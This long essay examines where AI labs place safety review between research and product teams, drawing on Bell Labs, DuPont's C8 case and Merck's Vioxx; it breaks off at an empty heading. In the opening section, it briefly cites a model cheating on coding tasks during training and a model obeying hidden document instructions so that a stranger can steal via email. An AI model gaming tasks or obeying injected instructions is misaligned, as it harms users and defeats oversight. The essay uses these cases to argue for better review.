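# Where safety review sits when AI labs separate research from product: evidence from Bell Labs, drug companies, aerospace and the labs themselves

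## The handoff from research to product and the places a safety review can sit

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive with the new title of vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that a month later Google was preparing to do the opposite, by moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind, its research lab, to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

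Companies that build large AI models usually have a research team that creates and trains the model and a product team that turns it into something customers use, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. The product team is also responsible for the product's growth and revenue. Within this arrangement, safety reviewers find out what harm the product could do and judge whether the company may release it. Their position on the organization chart affects how much they know about the model and what they risk by objecting. Makers of telephones, chemicals, drugs, spacecraft, submarines and airliners faced both problems before AI companies did, when they decided where to put their own reviewers.

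### From training to release

The research team first pretrains a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which teaches it language and a good deal of knowledge. In post-training, the team uses worked examples and rewards for good answers to turn the raw model into an assistant. The people doing this learn things about the model that no one asked them to record, for instance that it began to cheat on one kind of coding task and stopped after a fix that nobody quite understood.

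A handoff is the point at which responsibility for a technology passes from one group to another. The trainers then make the first handoff, giving a version of the model to evaluators, who measure whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The evaluators also try by hand to get it to do things it should refuse. They work against a deadline, sometimes on a version the trainers are still changing.

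At the second handoff, the model goes to the product team. Product engineers write standing instructions for it, add filters and connect it to other software, such as a web browser or the customer's email. The resulting product can be dangerous in ways the model alone was not. For example, a model that occasionally obeys instructions hidden in a document does little harm in a test, but once it can send email, a stranger can use such instructions to steal from the user.

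In the third handoff, the finished product and a file of test results and promised safeguards go to whoever decides on release. This handoff and the decisions just before it make up the point of deployment.

The handoffs continue after release. The company swaps in a newer version, adds memory or voice, or opens the product to schools, and each update is itself a small release. Support staff who read complaints now also have to pass what they learn back to the researchers training the next version. Companies blur these steps and run several at once, so the count of three is a simplification.

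### Four places for the review

In embedded review, the reviewers report to the team whose work they check. Reviewers who sit in research can attend the trainers' meetings, test half-finished versions and ask for changes while they are still easy to make. But they also depend on the head of research for budget and promotion, and heads of research build their reputations on stronger models.

Reviewers inside the product team are also embedded. They know the filters, the customers and the complaints, but they learn about what happened during training late and mostly from documents. They also report to a manager who decides their bonuses and has a launch date to meet.

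A company can instead assign safety review to a central function such as legal, policy or compliance, which serves every team and can hold every product to one standard. This counts as independent review because the reviewers' reporting line and budget are outside the team they check. But being independent of the team doesn't make them independent of the company's wish to sell. A policy division also worries about regulators and press coverage, and may spend little time on a hazard unlikely to attract either. It also learns about the model second-hand.

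A committee of executives or a board of directors may sit above all of these. It can weigh harm against revenue and overrule anyone below it. It is also the furthest from the model, because it meets only occasionally and reads summaries that other people wrote. It can take in only so much information. The organization theorist Jay Galbraith described "management by exception", in which subordinates send unforeseen problems up to a manager and wait for instructions. *Hospital Organizational Structure and Information Processing* (Winasti, Berden and van Merode, 2023) applies his work to a Dutch hospital and repeats his warning that the hierarchy runs out of capacity to process exceptions as they multiply. A lab that ships an update every few weeks could overload a committee in this way.

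A company can put safety review in more than one place. It might have testers in research, abuse monitoring in product, a central legal team and a committee that signs off.

### What a reorganization can move

News of a reorganization usually comes down to a name: the safety team now reports to so-and-so. That settles one matter out of four.

A company can move its testers without moving the computers, unreleased models and permissions they need to do any testing. Control over the results is a separate matter, which depends on who sees the raw outcomes, who writes the summary that executives read, and whether testers can report a bad result upward without a manager's consent.

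Safety reviews also differ in stop authority, the formal power to delay or block a release, as opposed to the right to give advice. Much depends on what happens when the reviewer doesn't act. An overworked reviewer will delay a launch that needs their signature, but let through one that goes ahead unless they object. Finally, reviews differ in reporting line, the chain of managers who set the reviewers' budget, pay and promotion.

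Any of these can change without changing the others. A company could seat its testers beside the people who train the models and have the board fund the testers' salaries. It could also give a central office the power to block a launch while research keeps the only full copy of the results, which would leave the office with little information for deciding when to use that power. OpenAI's decision to have its safety teams report to a research executive sets the reporting line but does not by itself determine who can stop a launch.

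### Why groups lose knowledge at a handoff

Specialization is part of the explanation. The management scholars Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch used questionnaires and interviews with senior executives to compare the sales, production and research departments of six industrial organizations. Each department dealt with a different part of the outside world (the market, the technical and economic conditions of production, and science, respectively) and needed its own way of working. According to a summary of their 1967 article by Talking About Organizations, a podcast on classic management texts, the firms with the best economic results had highly specialized departments and also coordinated those departments' work well. Their book *Organization and environment*, published the same year, included cases from the American chemical, food and packaging industries.

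If Lawrence and Lorsch were right, a lab needs people whose job is to connect research with product, and it gains little by making its researchers think more like product managers. Galbraith called this an "integrating" role. Winasti and colleagues describe a range of arrangements for it, from managers who talk to each other but have no formal power to a matrix in which staff answer to two lines of authority. This is thin evidence about safety review, though, because Lawrence and Lorsch studied only six firms and judged success by economic performance, not by accidents avoided.

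A good memo often doesn't solve the problem, and the innovation scholar von Hippel (1994) explained why in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*. He defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra expense of getting it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use, so stickiness depends on the receiver as much as on the message. For example, a detailed account of a training run may be easy for another trainer to use but nearly useless to a lawyer.

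Some information is sticky, or hard to transfer, because it is tacit knowledge, which experienced people have but have not written down. Swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and most of them probably don't know they do it. Other information is sticky because there is too much of it to send. von Hippel quotes a scientist on the difficulty of copying a gravity-wave detector. Whether a copy works might depend on how the original's builder glued one component and on the technician's habit of laying a physics journal on top as a weight, a detail nobody would think to put in the instructions.

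Transferring technology can be expensive even when both sides want it to succeed. The economist David Teece studied 26 international technology transfers and counted only the cost of passing on know-how that the machines and blueprints did not already contain. That cost ranged from 2% to 59% of the total project cost and averaged 19%.

Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre's study of 27 breakdowns in circuit-board assembly machines is more useful for safety review. The machines' designers worked in a development lab two to three hours' drive from the plant. To diagnose a fault, they would watch the machine fail, drive back to the lab to analyse the data, and often return for more. The work changed location about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. Each fact they needed was easy to send, but the designers couldn't tell which facts mattered until somebody had been to the plant and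 tried things. Reviewers of an AI model are in much the same position. They can ask the trainers for anything, but they don't know in advance which oddity in training will matter once the product team connects the model to a customer's email. A single report at the handoff gives them no way to go back and ask.

Companies can reduce the need to move knowledge between teams by dividing a task so that each part draws on knowledge held in one place. Von Hippel compares two ways of splitting the design of an aircraft between two firms. In the first, one firm designs the body and the other the engine. In the second, one designs the front half and the other the back half, which would require the firms to communicate constantly. A lab that assigns "model safety" to research and "product safety" to the product team is hoping for a division of the first kind, but the email example suggests that some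 hazards involve both the model and the product.

Companies can also pay to write the knowledge down, and their incentive to do so grows with the number of times they expect to reuse it. So a lab will readily automate the tests it runs on every model, but nobody will write down an odd observation about one model's behaviour in one week of training, which may be useful only once. It is less certain how far the theory holds in general. A later progress review, *Explorations of the Impact of "Sticky" Local Information* (von Hippel, 1998), still described the work linking stickiness to where people solve problems as initial.

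The discussion so far has treated expense as the only obstacle, as if everyone wanted the same thing. Management scholar Paul Carlile first studied how knowledge differed among four departments making one mass-produced product, in *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002). His later framework, in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004), does not assume that everyone wants the same thing. It sorts the boundaries between specialties by what people on both sides must share to work across them.

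At a syntactic boundary, a common language is enough. If evaluators and product engineers agree on what "refuses 98% of dangerous requests" measures, one side can send the number and the other can use it. At a semantic boundary, something new has made the meaning of the number unclear, and the two groups have to work out a common one. For example, if the model can now act for hours without supervision, 98% may no longer mean what it meant for a chatbot that only answered questions. At a pragmatic boundary, their interests also differ. If the evaluators want another month and the product team has promised customers a date, a clearer explanation of the test will not settle the matter. They have to bargain, and at least one side has to give up part of its plan.

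Carlile (2004) argues in *The Dynamics of Firm Knowledge and Competitive Advantage* that the typical failure is to treat a conflict of interests as a problem of transferring knowledge. His example is jet engines. In the early 1990s General Electric began selling its engines at cost and earning its money on maintenance, so it needed engines that were easy to service. It let maintenance staff work with the design engineers and, in some cases, press for design changes, which changed who had the power to question whom. Its rival Pratt and Whitney bought service companies but left its products and organization as they were. Those service companies made money on General Electric's engines and, in most cases, lost money on Pratt and Whitney's own. The case is about profit, and Carlile chose it to illustrate a theory he already held, so it doesn't test that theory. It fits a familiar complaint from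 safety staff that managers received the report and changed nothing.

Labs can fail at the easy boundary too. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes a former OpenAI employee who said safety procedures were "very siloed" even for people inside the company and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised." This is one person's recollection, but a reviewer who can't tell what the company promised can hardly check whether it kept its promises.

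### Closeness, distance and a worked example

Reviewers who work close to the people training a model know more about it but are less independent. The work on sticky information favours putting reviewers next to the trainers, where they can ask follow-up questions. The conflicts of interest Carlile describes are a reason to keep them apart, because a reviewer whose pay depends on the launch is bargaining with her own boss. Both arguments came up over OpenAI's merger. The company said it would give safety an earlier role in decisions, while The Next Web noted that critics thought it would weaken the power to delay a product. Distance from the trainers does not guarantee independence, however. Members of the Google team feared that their move would make them lose both independence and access to the developers' work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over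 AI safety*.

Losses add up quickly over several handoffs. Suppose the trainers of a model know of 100 hazards, and at each of the three handoffs people pass on 80% of the hazards they know about. The evaluators hear of 80, the product team of 64, and the people deciding on release of about 51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). The deciders never hear of the other 49 or so, even though nobody has lied or been especially careless. If better paperwork raised the share passed on at each handoff to 90%, they would still not hear of about 27.

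Suppose one tester instead follows the product from training to the release meeting, staying with the model while the product team builds around it. If she learns of 80 of the 100 hazards while working beside the trainers, all 80 reach the release decision, because the two later losses disappear. For three ordinary handoffs to do as well, each would have to pass on about 93% of the hazards it receives. If the company also keeps the written reports, they may catch some of the 20 hazards she missed. They would catch about ten if the reports and the tester miss hazards independently, and fewer if the hazards that are hard to write down are also the ones she was unlikely to notice.

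The 80% is made up, and the arithmetic leaves out the hazards that evaluators and product engineers discover themselves and the fact that some hazards matter far more than others. It also assumes that the tester says everything she knows. Suppose the company drops the written reports and relies on her alone, but the people she would embarrass set her pay. If she therefore keeps quiet about more than 36% of the hazards she has learned of, fewer than 51 reach the meeting, and the company would have done better with the three handoffs.

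## Two industrial laboratories: Bell and DuPont

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, stationed about a fifth of its technical staff at the factories that built its designs, and a separate department checked what those factories shipped. Bell's case is evidence more about reliability than injury, because a bad telephone seldom hurts anyone. It also comes from a regulated monopoly, which could recover the cost of careful work from its subscribers. DuPont, the chemical company, set up a laboratory to study its products' effects on people, and that laboratory learned a good deal about a chemical used to make Teflon decades before the public did.

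### How Bell divided the work

Before 1984 most Americans got their telephone service from the Bell System, a group of companies under American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T). Local operating companies ran the exchanges and dealt with subscribers, and an AT&T department connected them over long distances. Bell Laboratories designed the equipment and Western Electric made it. These were separate corporations linked by AT&T's shareholdings. According to Western Electric's handbook for new managers (1964), AT&T owned 99.82% of Western Electric, co-owned Bell Laboratories with Western Electric, and held a majority of the stock in 21 of the 23 operating companies.

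Both owners paid for the Laboratories' telephone work. AT&T funded research and the planning of new systems, while Western Electric funded the development and design of equipment it was going to make. The engineers designing a particular switch therefore depended on the manufacturer for their budget, while the researchers looking for new principles did not. The operating companies' standard contract did not oblige them to buy anything from Western Electric, but they bought much of their equipment there anyway. Western Electric's handbook attributes this to good products and low prices, but it was written for the company's own recruits and could be expected to favor the company.

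Mervin Kelly, who became president of the Laboratories in 1951, described their organization in a 1950 lecture to the Royal Society in London, *Bell Telephone Laboratories—an example of an institute of creative technology*. John Pierce, an engineer who worked under Kelly, later drew on his talks and writings to summarize his views on organization in *Mervin Joe Kelly* (1975). According to Pierce, Kelly divided the work before manufacture into three areas.

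Research and "fundamental development" had no schedule. Fundamental development meant learning enough about a discovery to design things with it, and Kelly left it unscheduled because nobody could predict how long that would take. In specific development, engineers followed a detailed programme, from a laboratory model through a field-tested preproduction model to a final design for the factory. Systems engineers worked between these two areas and decided what to develop, for what purpose and at what cost.

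The systems engineers are the group most relevant to handoffs. Kelly assigned about 10% of the scientific and technical staff to systems engineering, and recruited them largely from research, development and telephone operations so that they could understand people in each area. Their role was close to the integrating role that Galbraith described, but with more authority. When Kelly set up the department in 1948, he let its members help run projects and report on them, in addition to planning. Some took this as a duty to control the course of development.

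The reviewers could also delay the start of a project. Before work began on the Nike anti-aircraft missile, a planning study found that the necessary knowledge existed except in one part of radar technology. The Laboratories sent that problem back to research and did not begin the project until it was solved. Kelly said he had seen other large military projects mix research with development to save time and lose time instead. He was defending his own system, and he named no projects, so his claim cannot be checked. Still, the Nike reviewers did find a gap in knowledge before a launch date made it harder to admit.

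### Barriers and bonds

Kelly wanted basic research kept in a single unit, or at most joined with closely related applied research, and run by experts in it. That protects research but risks cutting it off from everyone else. Jack Morton, who led the development of the transistor at Bell, worked out the most explicit answer to this problem. He spent his whole career at the Laboratories and was vice-president of electronic technology when he died in 1971 (Sparks, *Jack Andrew Morton*).

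In *Organizing for Innovation* (1971), Morton argued that organization and location can each act as a bond or a barrier between two groups. He thought groups with different bosses should share a building, and groups in different places should belong to the same organization, because two barriers would stop them communicating. Two bonds would let the more urgent work crowd out the rest, so designers who worked for a factory manager on the factory floor would spend their days fixing production problems.

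Bell applied this rule from discovery to manufacture. Researchers and the developers of new components worked in separate departments but shared the site at Murray Hill, New Jersey. The developers there belonged to the same company as those at a distant factory. At the factory, Bell Laboratories engineers worked side by side with Western Electric engineers, though they had different employers.

Pierce traces these factory outposts, called branch laboratories, to a plan that Kelly outlined in 1943, and says they tied the last stage of design to the people responsible for manufacture. They also kept the central sites from growing too large and gave each outpost some independence in its own field. By 1964 the Laboratories had branches at ten Western Electric locations, from Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts to Winston-Salem in North Carolina. About 70% of the technical staff worked in development,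 and slightly less than a third of these developers worked in the branches.

The transistor followed this route. After its invention at Murray Hill, the Laboratories immediately formed a development group that worked closely with the scientists to learn what designers would need to know. In 1951, according to IEEE's *Bell Labs Celebrates 100th Anniversary*, the Western Electric factory at Allentown, Pennsylvania, became the first to manufacture transistors. Allentown later had one of the branch laboratories, so a designer there could walk over to inspect a failing production line, while the designers in von Hippel and Tyre's study had to drive a long way to do so.

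Morton's rule is attractive for safety review because the branch laboratories let engineers learn about the factory without reporting to its manager. But the separation at Bell was weaker than it looked on the organization chart, since Western Electric paid for the development work that many of these engineers did.

The arrangement also depended on the people at the top. Pierce called Kelly "an almost supernatural force", but warned that under weaker leaders research could drift away from the company's purpose and other departments could ignore it. Systems engineers could lose touch with both current research and the practical problems of making and running equipment. He thought even Kelly had found it hard to bridge these gaps. Pierce also noted that the times had been favourable, because telephone service brought in steadier income than selling products in a market.

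### Checking the factory on the customer's behalf

Branch engineers helped the factory make a design properly. Other people had to inspect the results, and Bell moved this job more than once. In the early 1900s AT&T's engineering department tested and inspected all the telephones that Western Electric made. In 1907 AT&T merged its research and development staff into Western Electric's, and Western Electric began inspecting its own products. When Bell Laboratories opened in 1925, it had an Inspection Engineering Department, so some of the inspection work was again done outside Western Electric, though Western Electric owned half of Bell Laboratories.

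*Corporate Learning and Quality Control at the Bell System, 1877–1929* (Miranti, 2005) describes a gradual effort to coordinate quality work between Bell's companies, and between its staff offices and production managers. Bell's engineers also made inspection much cheaper by applying probability theory to it. A department for such work was still a novelty in the 1920s, according to a Bell Laboratories advertisement (1946).

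An inspector can judge a large batch from a small random sample, so a small staff can check a very large factory. Suppose 5% of the telephones in a very large batch are faulty. An inspector who tests 100 of them will find at least one bad telephone about 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). If only 1% are faulty, she will still find at least one about 63% of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence that the batch is the worse one. She has to count the failures, and the people running the inspection have to agree in advance how many are too many.

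Western Electric used statistics to control its production and also audited the finished products. Bell Laboratories used the audit results to give the operating companies evidence of the quality of the products they received (Karraker, *Product quality assurance*, 1957). By 1981 the Laboratories had a Quality Assurance Center with a formal duty to those companies to ensure that products bought from Western Electric "will meet quality standards and will perform as the designers intended" (*The Quality Measurement Plan (QMP)*, 1981). This spared each operating company from inspecting its own deliveries.

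The center audited products mainly where they changed hands, either within Western Electric or between Western Electric and an operating company. It also ran sample surveys of the troubles that users reported in the field. Its inspectors belonged to two Western Electric organizations that acted as its agents. This arrangement mixed embedded and independent review, because the inspectors worked for the manufacturer under a scheme that the laboratory oversaw for the customer.

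The rules for each audit were set beforehand. They covered how to draw the sample, what counted as a defect and what to do with products that failed. A factory manager with a late shipment would have a strong interest in arguing that a defect was minor, which is the kind of bargaining Carlile described. That argument is easier to resist when everyone accepted the definition before the shipment existed. The people who made the equipment remained responsible for the quality of manufacture, and Bell Laboratories for the quality of design; the center took over neither responsibility.

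Sampling is good at finding telephones that differ from the design, but it can miss a fault in the design itself, because every telephone has that fault and may still pass a test of whether it performs as the designers intended. The field surveys might catch the fault, but only after customers had the telephones. The center was also less independent of the designers than of the factory, because the designers and the auditors both worked for Bell Laboratories.

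### The breakup and the outages

On 1 January 1984 the settlement of a government antitrust suit broke up the Bell System, and seven new regional companies took over local telephone service. AT&T kept the long-distance network, the manufacturing business and Bell Laboratories. Shortly before the breakup, the Laboratories employed 25,000 people at twenty locations, according to American Heritage's *Bell Labs* (2025). Jon Gertner, a historian of the Laboratories, has suggested that their secret was their connection to a huge manufacturer and, through it, to a working network. In a passage reproduced on Slashdot, he mentions this connection alongside the money from the monopoly. The breakup cut the Laboratories' connection to the local companies.

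The local companies could now buy switches from anyone, and the settlement barred them from making their own. They jointly owned a new organization, Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), which drew some of its staff from Bell Laboratories and evaluated suppliers' equipment for them. The people checking the equipment now worked for the buyers, which made them more independent of the manufacturers than the old Quality Assurance Center had been. But they were also outside the companies that designed the equipment, so they had less chance of hearing what the designers knew and hadn't written down.

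Six years later, on 15 January 1990, AT&T's long-distance network failed for about nine hours, and roughly half of attempted calls did not go through. Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1995) discusses the failure. A switch in New York developed a minor fault, took itself out of service for a few seconds to reset, and then began sending calls again. When a neighbouring switch received the first new call, it updated its records to show that the New York switch had recovered. If a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second, during this update, a software error made the neighbour reset as well. When the neighbour resumed sending calls, it could trigger resets in its own neighbours in the same way. All 114 switches had the same faulty software, which AT&T had installed a few weeks earlier.

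It is hard to blame this failure on the breakup. Bell Laboratories had designed the switch and its software, AT&T's manufacturing arm had built it, and AT&T ran the network, so the whole chain was still inside one company. Design and manufacturing had also stayed close. The switch came from a laboratory near Naperville, Illinois, that Bell had planned in the 1960s fairly close to Western Electric's Hawthorne factory, with a few of the manufacturer's engineers working inside it. Competition after 1984 may have pushed AT&T to change its software faster, but a monopoly has to update its software too, and this was a design error of the kind that an audit for conformity misses.

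The failures of the following summer are better evidence against the breakup. In late June and early July 1991, millions of customers in and around Washington, Los Angeles, Pittsburgh and San Francisco lost local service, some of them for hours. The regional companies had bought their signal-routing equipment from DSC Communications, an independent manufacturer in Texas. DSC had changed a few lines of a very large program and released the new version without its full round of tests because the change looked small.

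Before 1984 the local companies would probably have bought this equipment from Western Electric, and the manufacturer, auditor and customer would have belonged to the same group. After the breakup, a supplier could decide by itself that an update needed little testing, and the harm fell on other firms' subscribers. Bellcore could investigate afterwards, but it did not run DSC's testing. In this respect the breakup did create a new handoff between companies with different owners, and a bad update passed through it.

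But the old system might not have stopped the update. AT&T's 1990 failure also began with a small error in new software, even though AT&T had every advantage of common ownership. The technology had changed as well as the companies. Telephone networks had come to rely on a few computers to route the signals for many exchanges, so one error could spread much further than the effects of a broken relay.

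The Bell System had its own disasters. A fire in a Manhattan exchange in 1975 cut off about 170,000 telephones for about three weeks. A fair test would compare outage rates before and after the 1984 breakup, but the national figures for that don't exist because the Federal Communications Commission only began requiring companies to report large outages in 1992. The computer scientist Richard Kuhn studied two years of those reports in *Sources of Failure in the Public Switched Telephone Network* (1997) and found that software errors caused about 14% of the outages but only 2% of the service time that customers lost. So bad software was not causing widespread failures in the decade after the breakup, though the headlines of 1990 and 1991 suggested it was.

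An outage that September came closest to a safety problem. AT&T lost power at a Manhattan switching centre after staff missed alarms showing that it was running on batteries. Air traffic controllers depended on the centre's circuits, and the failure disrupted flights at the New York airports for hours. AT&T owned the building, the equipment and the network, so the breakup explains little about this outage either.

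The effect of later reorganizations was more gradual. The old Bell sites around Allentown passed through a series of owners, including Lucent, Agere and Broadcom, while many employees kept the same offices and telephone numbers, according to IEEE. In Morton's terms, the bond of location outlasted the organization that had given it a purpose. (Avaya, another successor to part of the Bell System, later provided the data for a study of reorganization and software defects.)

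### Haskell Laboratory

DuPont took up toxicology after its doctors began finding bladder cancer in the early 1930s in men who made dyes at its plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. In 1935 the company opened the Haskell Laboratory of Industrial Toxicology to test the chemicals it used and sold. It hired the pathologist Wilhelm Hueper, who had warned the company about the danger to dye workers. Hueper and his colleagues showed that beta-naphthylamine, one of the dye ingredients, caused bladder tumours in dogs.

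The research DuPont paid for had therefore answered the question. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, describes what happened next in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). Hueper visited the plant and found it suspiciously clean, and a worker told him the staff had been up cleaning it for his visit. He asked to see another building and found chemical powder all over it. He complained in writing to the head of DuPont. The company then barred him from its plants and dismissed him in 1937. It went on making beta-naphthylamine until 1955.

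Hueper could run experiments but could not change how the plant worked, and he lost access to it as soon as he reported what he had seen. Both limits came up again with PFOA, a chemical that DuPont began buying from 3M in 1951 and used to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA, which DuPont called C8, keeps the ingredients of Teflon evenly dispersed in water while they react. It lasts a very long time in the environment and stays in human blood for years.

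*The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) uses internal industry documents from 1961 to 2006 to compare what the manufacturers knew with what they made public. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials could enlarge the livers of rats at low doses, and advised extreme care in handling them. By 1970 Haskell had found C8 to be highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 it reported that dogs had died two days after a single dose. The documents came out through lawsuits against DuPont, and lawyers look for damaging memos, so they are not a random sample of the company's files and should be used with caution to judge its general conduct. This matters less for showing that the laboratory had these results, since one memo is enough to establish that.

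The company did act on some of the warnings. In 1981, after 3M reported eye defects in the offspring of rats given C8, DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to it. It also looked into births among its workers. Gaber and colleagues report that two of eight pregnant employees who had worked with C8 had babies with birth defects. If about 3% of all babies have a serious defect, two or more in eight births would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Eight births can't establish a cause, but a result like that is reason for a larger study and for telling the women. According to Gaber and colleagues, DuPont neither published the finding nor told its employees, and in an internal memo the next year it denied that there was any evidence C8 had caused birth defects at DuPont.

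### The decision of 1984

In 1984 DuPont found C8 in drinking water near the plant. In May of that year, managers met at its Wilmington headquarters to discuss what to do about the plant's emissions. They had ways to cut the emissions but considered none economically attractive. According to a summary of the meeting that later came out in litigation, the legal and medical departments would want to eliminate the chemical entirely and had no incentive to take any other position.

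This remark shows a weakness of independent review that would not appear on an organization chart. The managers discounted the judgement of the doctors and lawyers because those reviewers did not have to meet the Teflon business's profit targets, although that independence is the usual argument for trusting them. DuPont kept using C8, and emissions from the plant continued to rise in the 1990s.

Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales (2017) used DuPont's documents to reconstruct the decision in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* They rejected ignorance and bad governance as explanations. They argued that polluting was the profitable choice at the time, given reasonable guesses about the chance of getting caught, though it eventually cost the company around a billion dollars. If they are right, a better report from Haskell would have changed little, because the managers already had the information and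 were weighing profit against harm that would mostly fall on other people.

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, however, a manufacturer that learns a chemical may pose a substantial risk to health must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2004 the EPA accused DuPont of breaking this rule. It said the company had known since 1981 that the chemical had passed from at least one pregnant worker to her fetus, and had known by 1991 that local water supplies contained more of it than was safe under DuPont's own guideline. According to the agency, DuPont reported neither fact when it should have. DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under a federal environmental law. Gaber and colleagues compare the penalty with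 about $1 billion in annual revenue from the chemical's products. At that rate, the whole settlement equaled roughly six days of sales.

DuPont admitted no liability. Its general counsel said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently from the agency, and DuPont maintained that nobody had shown C8 to harm human health. Later findings supported part of that defence. 3M concluded that the eye defects in its rats came from the way technicians had prepared the tissue. A panel of three epidemiologists, whom DuPont and the residents suing it had chosen together, studied the communities around the plant and found no probable link between C8 and birth defects. But in 2011 and 2012 the same panel found probable links to six other conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont's managers could not have known those results in 1984, but they did know that the chemical was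 toxic to animals, stayed in the blood and was in their neighbours' water.

### Who could act on the knowledge

Bell's auditors and the staff at Haskell reported to very different audiences. Bell's auditors reported on telephones to the companies that installed and repaired them. An operating company lost money on bad equipment, and its contract let it buy elsewhere. AT&T owned nearly all of the manufacturer and most of the operating companies, so it paid for defects either way. The auditors also had rules for what to do when a product failed.

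Haskell's toxicologists reported to the company that would have to pay for any action, and the people in danger were not its customers and did not know they were drinking the chemical. No audit rule fixed in advance how much C8 in the water would force the plant to cut its emissions. When DuPont later set a guideline for drinking water, it could exceed the figure without telling anyone outside the company. The toxicologists could make recommendations, and the plant could move workers to other jobs, but managers responsible for the Teflon business made the decision about emissions. The reporting law did not bypass these managers either, because it relied on the company to report its own unfavorable findings.

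DuPont's knowledge became public through a cattle farmer, Wilbur Tennant, whose animals were dying beside a DuPont landfill near the plant. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, sued the company in 1999 and obtained its internal files. In 2001 Bilott sent the EPA a long letter with the documents attached, some forty years after DuPont's chief toxicologist had advised handling the materials with extreme care.

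## Drug companies and regulators: Vioxx and the person legally responsible for drug safety

Drug companies need permission to sell a new drug, unlike DuPont, which could keep using C8 without anyone's approval. In the United States, they must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug's known benefits outweigh its known risks, so both the company and the regulator review its safety. Merck and the FDA both knew in 2000 that patients taking Vioxx, Merck's new painkiller, had suffered several times as many heart attacks as patients taking an older drug. Merck kept selling Vioxx until September 2004.

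### What trials can miss

A company first tests a compound in cells and animals. In phase I trials, doctors give it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they tolerate. In phase II they try it on perhaps a few hundred patients, and in phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing drug in hundreds or thousands more. The company sends the results to the FDA. If the agency approves the drug, the company's sales staff promote it to doctors, and millions of people may soon be using it. Doctors learn about the drug's dangers mainly from the label, the official prescribing information that the company and the FDA agree on.

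GAO's *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by Congress's auditors, explains why some harms show up only after this last handoff. Trials usually have too few patients to reveal a rare harm and are often too short to reveal a slow one. They also tend to exclude people who have other illnesses or take other medicines, though such people will take the drug later. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one user in 5,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials. The company would have a 55% chance of seeing no cases (0.9998³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). If two million people then took the drug, about 400 would lose their livers.

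Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and companies send the FDA reports of suspected side effects. These reports work well for unusual injuries but poorly for injuries that are common without the drug. A doctor whose elderly patient has a heart attack while taking a painkiller for arthritis has little reason to blame the painkiller, because elderly people have heart attacks anyway. According to GAO, the FDA's own safety staff examined such reports for Vioxx in 2001 and concluded that the reports could not show whether the drug was responsible. Finding out required comparing similar patients who did and did not take it.

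*The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), a report by the Institute of Medicine, argues that a drug's withdrawal doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake in approving it. After the Vioxx affair, the FDA had asked the institute, which advised the government on health, to examine the whole drug safety system. The institute's committee wanted the FDA to keep reassessing each drug for as long as people took it.

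### VIGOR

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, one of which helps protect the lining of the stomach. Vioxx (rofecoxib) mostly blocked the other. Merck paid for a trial called VIGOR to show that this spared the stomach. In the trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either 50 mg of Vioxx a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, or a standard dose of naproxen. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which drug each patient was taking. The trial excluded patients who needed aspirin to protect their hearts.

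Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study* gives a rate of 2.1 confirmed stomach and gut events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx, against 4.5 on naproxen. But serious clotting events, such as heart attacks, occurred at a rate of 1.67 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx, against 0.70 on naproxen. Treating a thousand such patients for a year with Vioxx instead of naproxen would have prevented about 24 stomach events and caused or failed to prevent about ten clotting events. Many of the stomach events were uncomplicated ulcers. Vioxx would have prevented about eight complicated ones, such as major bleeding, which is close to the number of extra clotting events.

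The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial in November 2000 as Bombardier and Weaver's *Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis*. The paper described the heart attack result as a lower rate among patients on naproxen, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected them. This was plausible because naproxen, like aspirin and unlike Vioxx, makes blood platelets less likely to clump together.

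The full count in VIGOR was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether Vioxx had multiplied the risk by five, naproxen had prevented 80% of heart attacks, or each drug had done part of this. Preventing 80% would have been astonishing, since aspirin had prevented about 44% in a large trial among American doctors. But with only 24 heart attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.7 to 20.1. At the bottom of that range, naproxen would have needed to prevent only about 41% (1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 0.41). Merck's explanation was therefore possible, but only if naproxen was about as good as aspirin and the true ratio was near the bottom of the range.

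In a March 2000 email that came out in litigation, Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and that he thought they came from the way Vioxx worked. He later said that evidence about naproxen had changed his mind. Merck could also cite a 2001 analysis, with its own employees among the authors, that pooled 23 trials and found no more cardiovascular events on Vioxx than on placebo. But most of those trials were not designed to look for heart attacks, and many were short.

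### The three missing heart attacks

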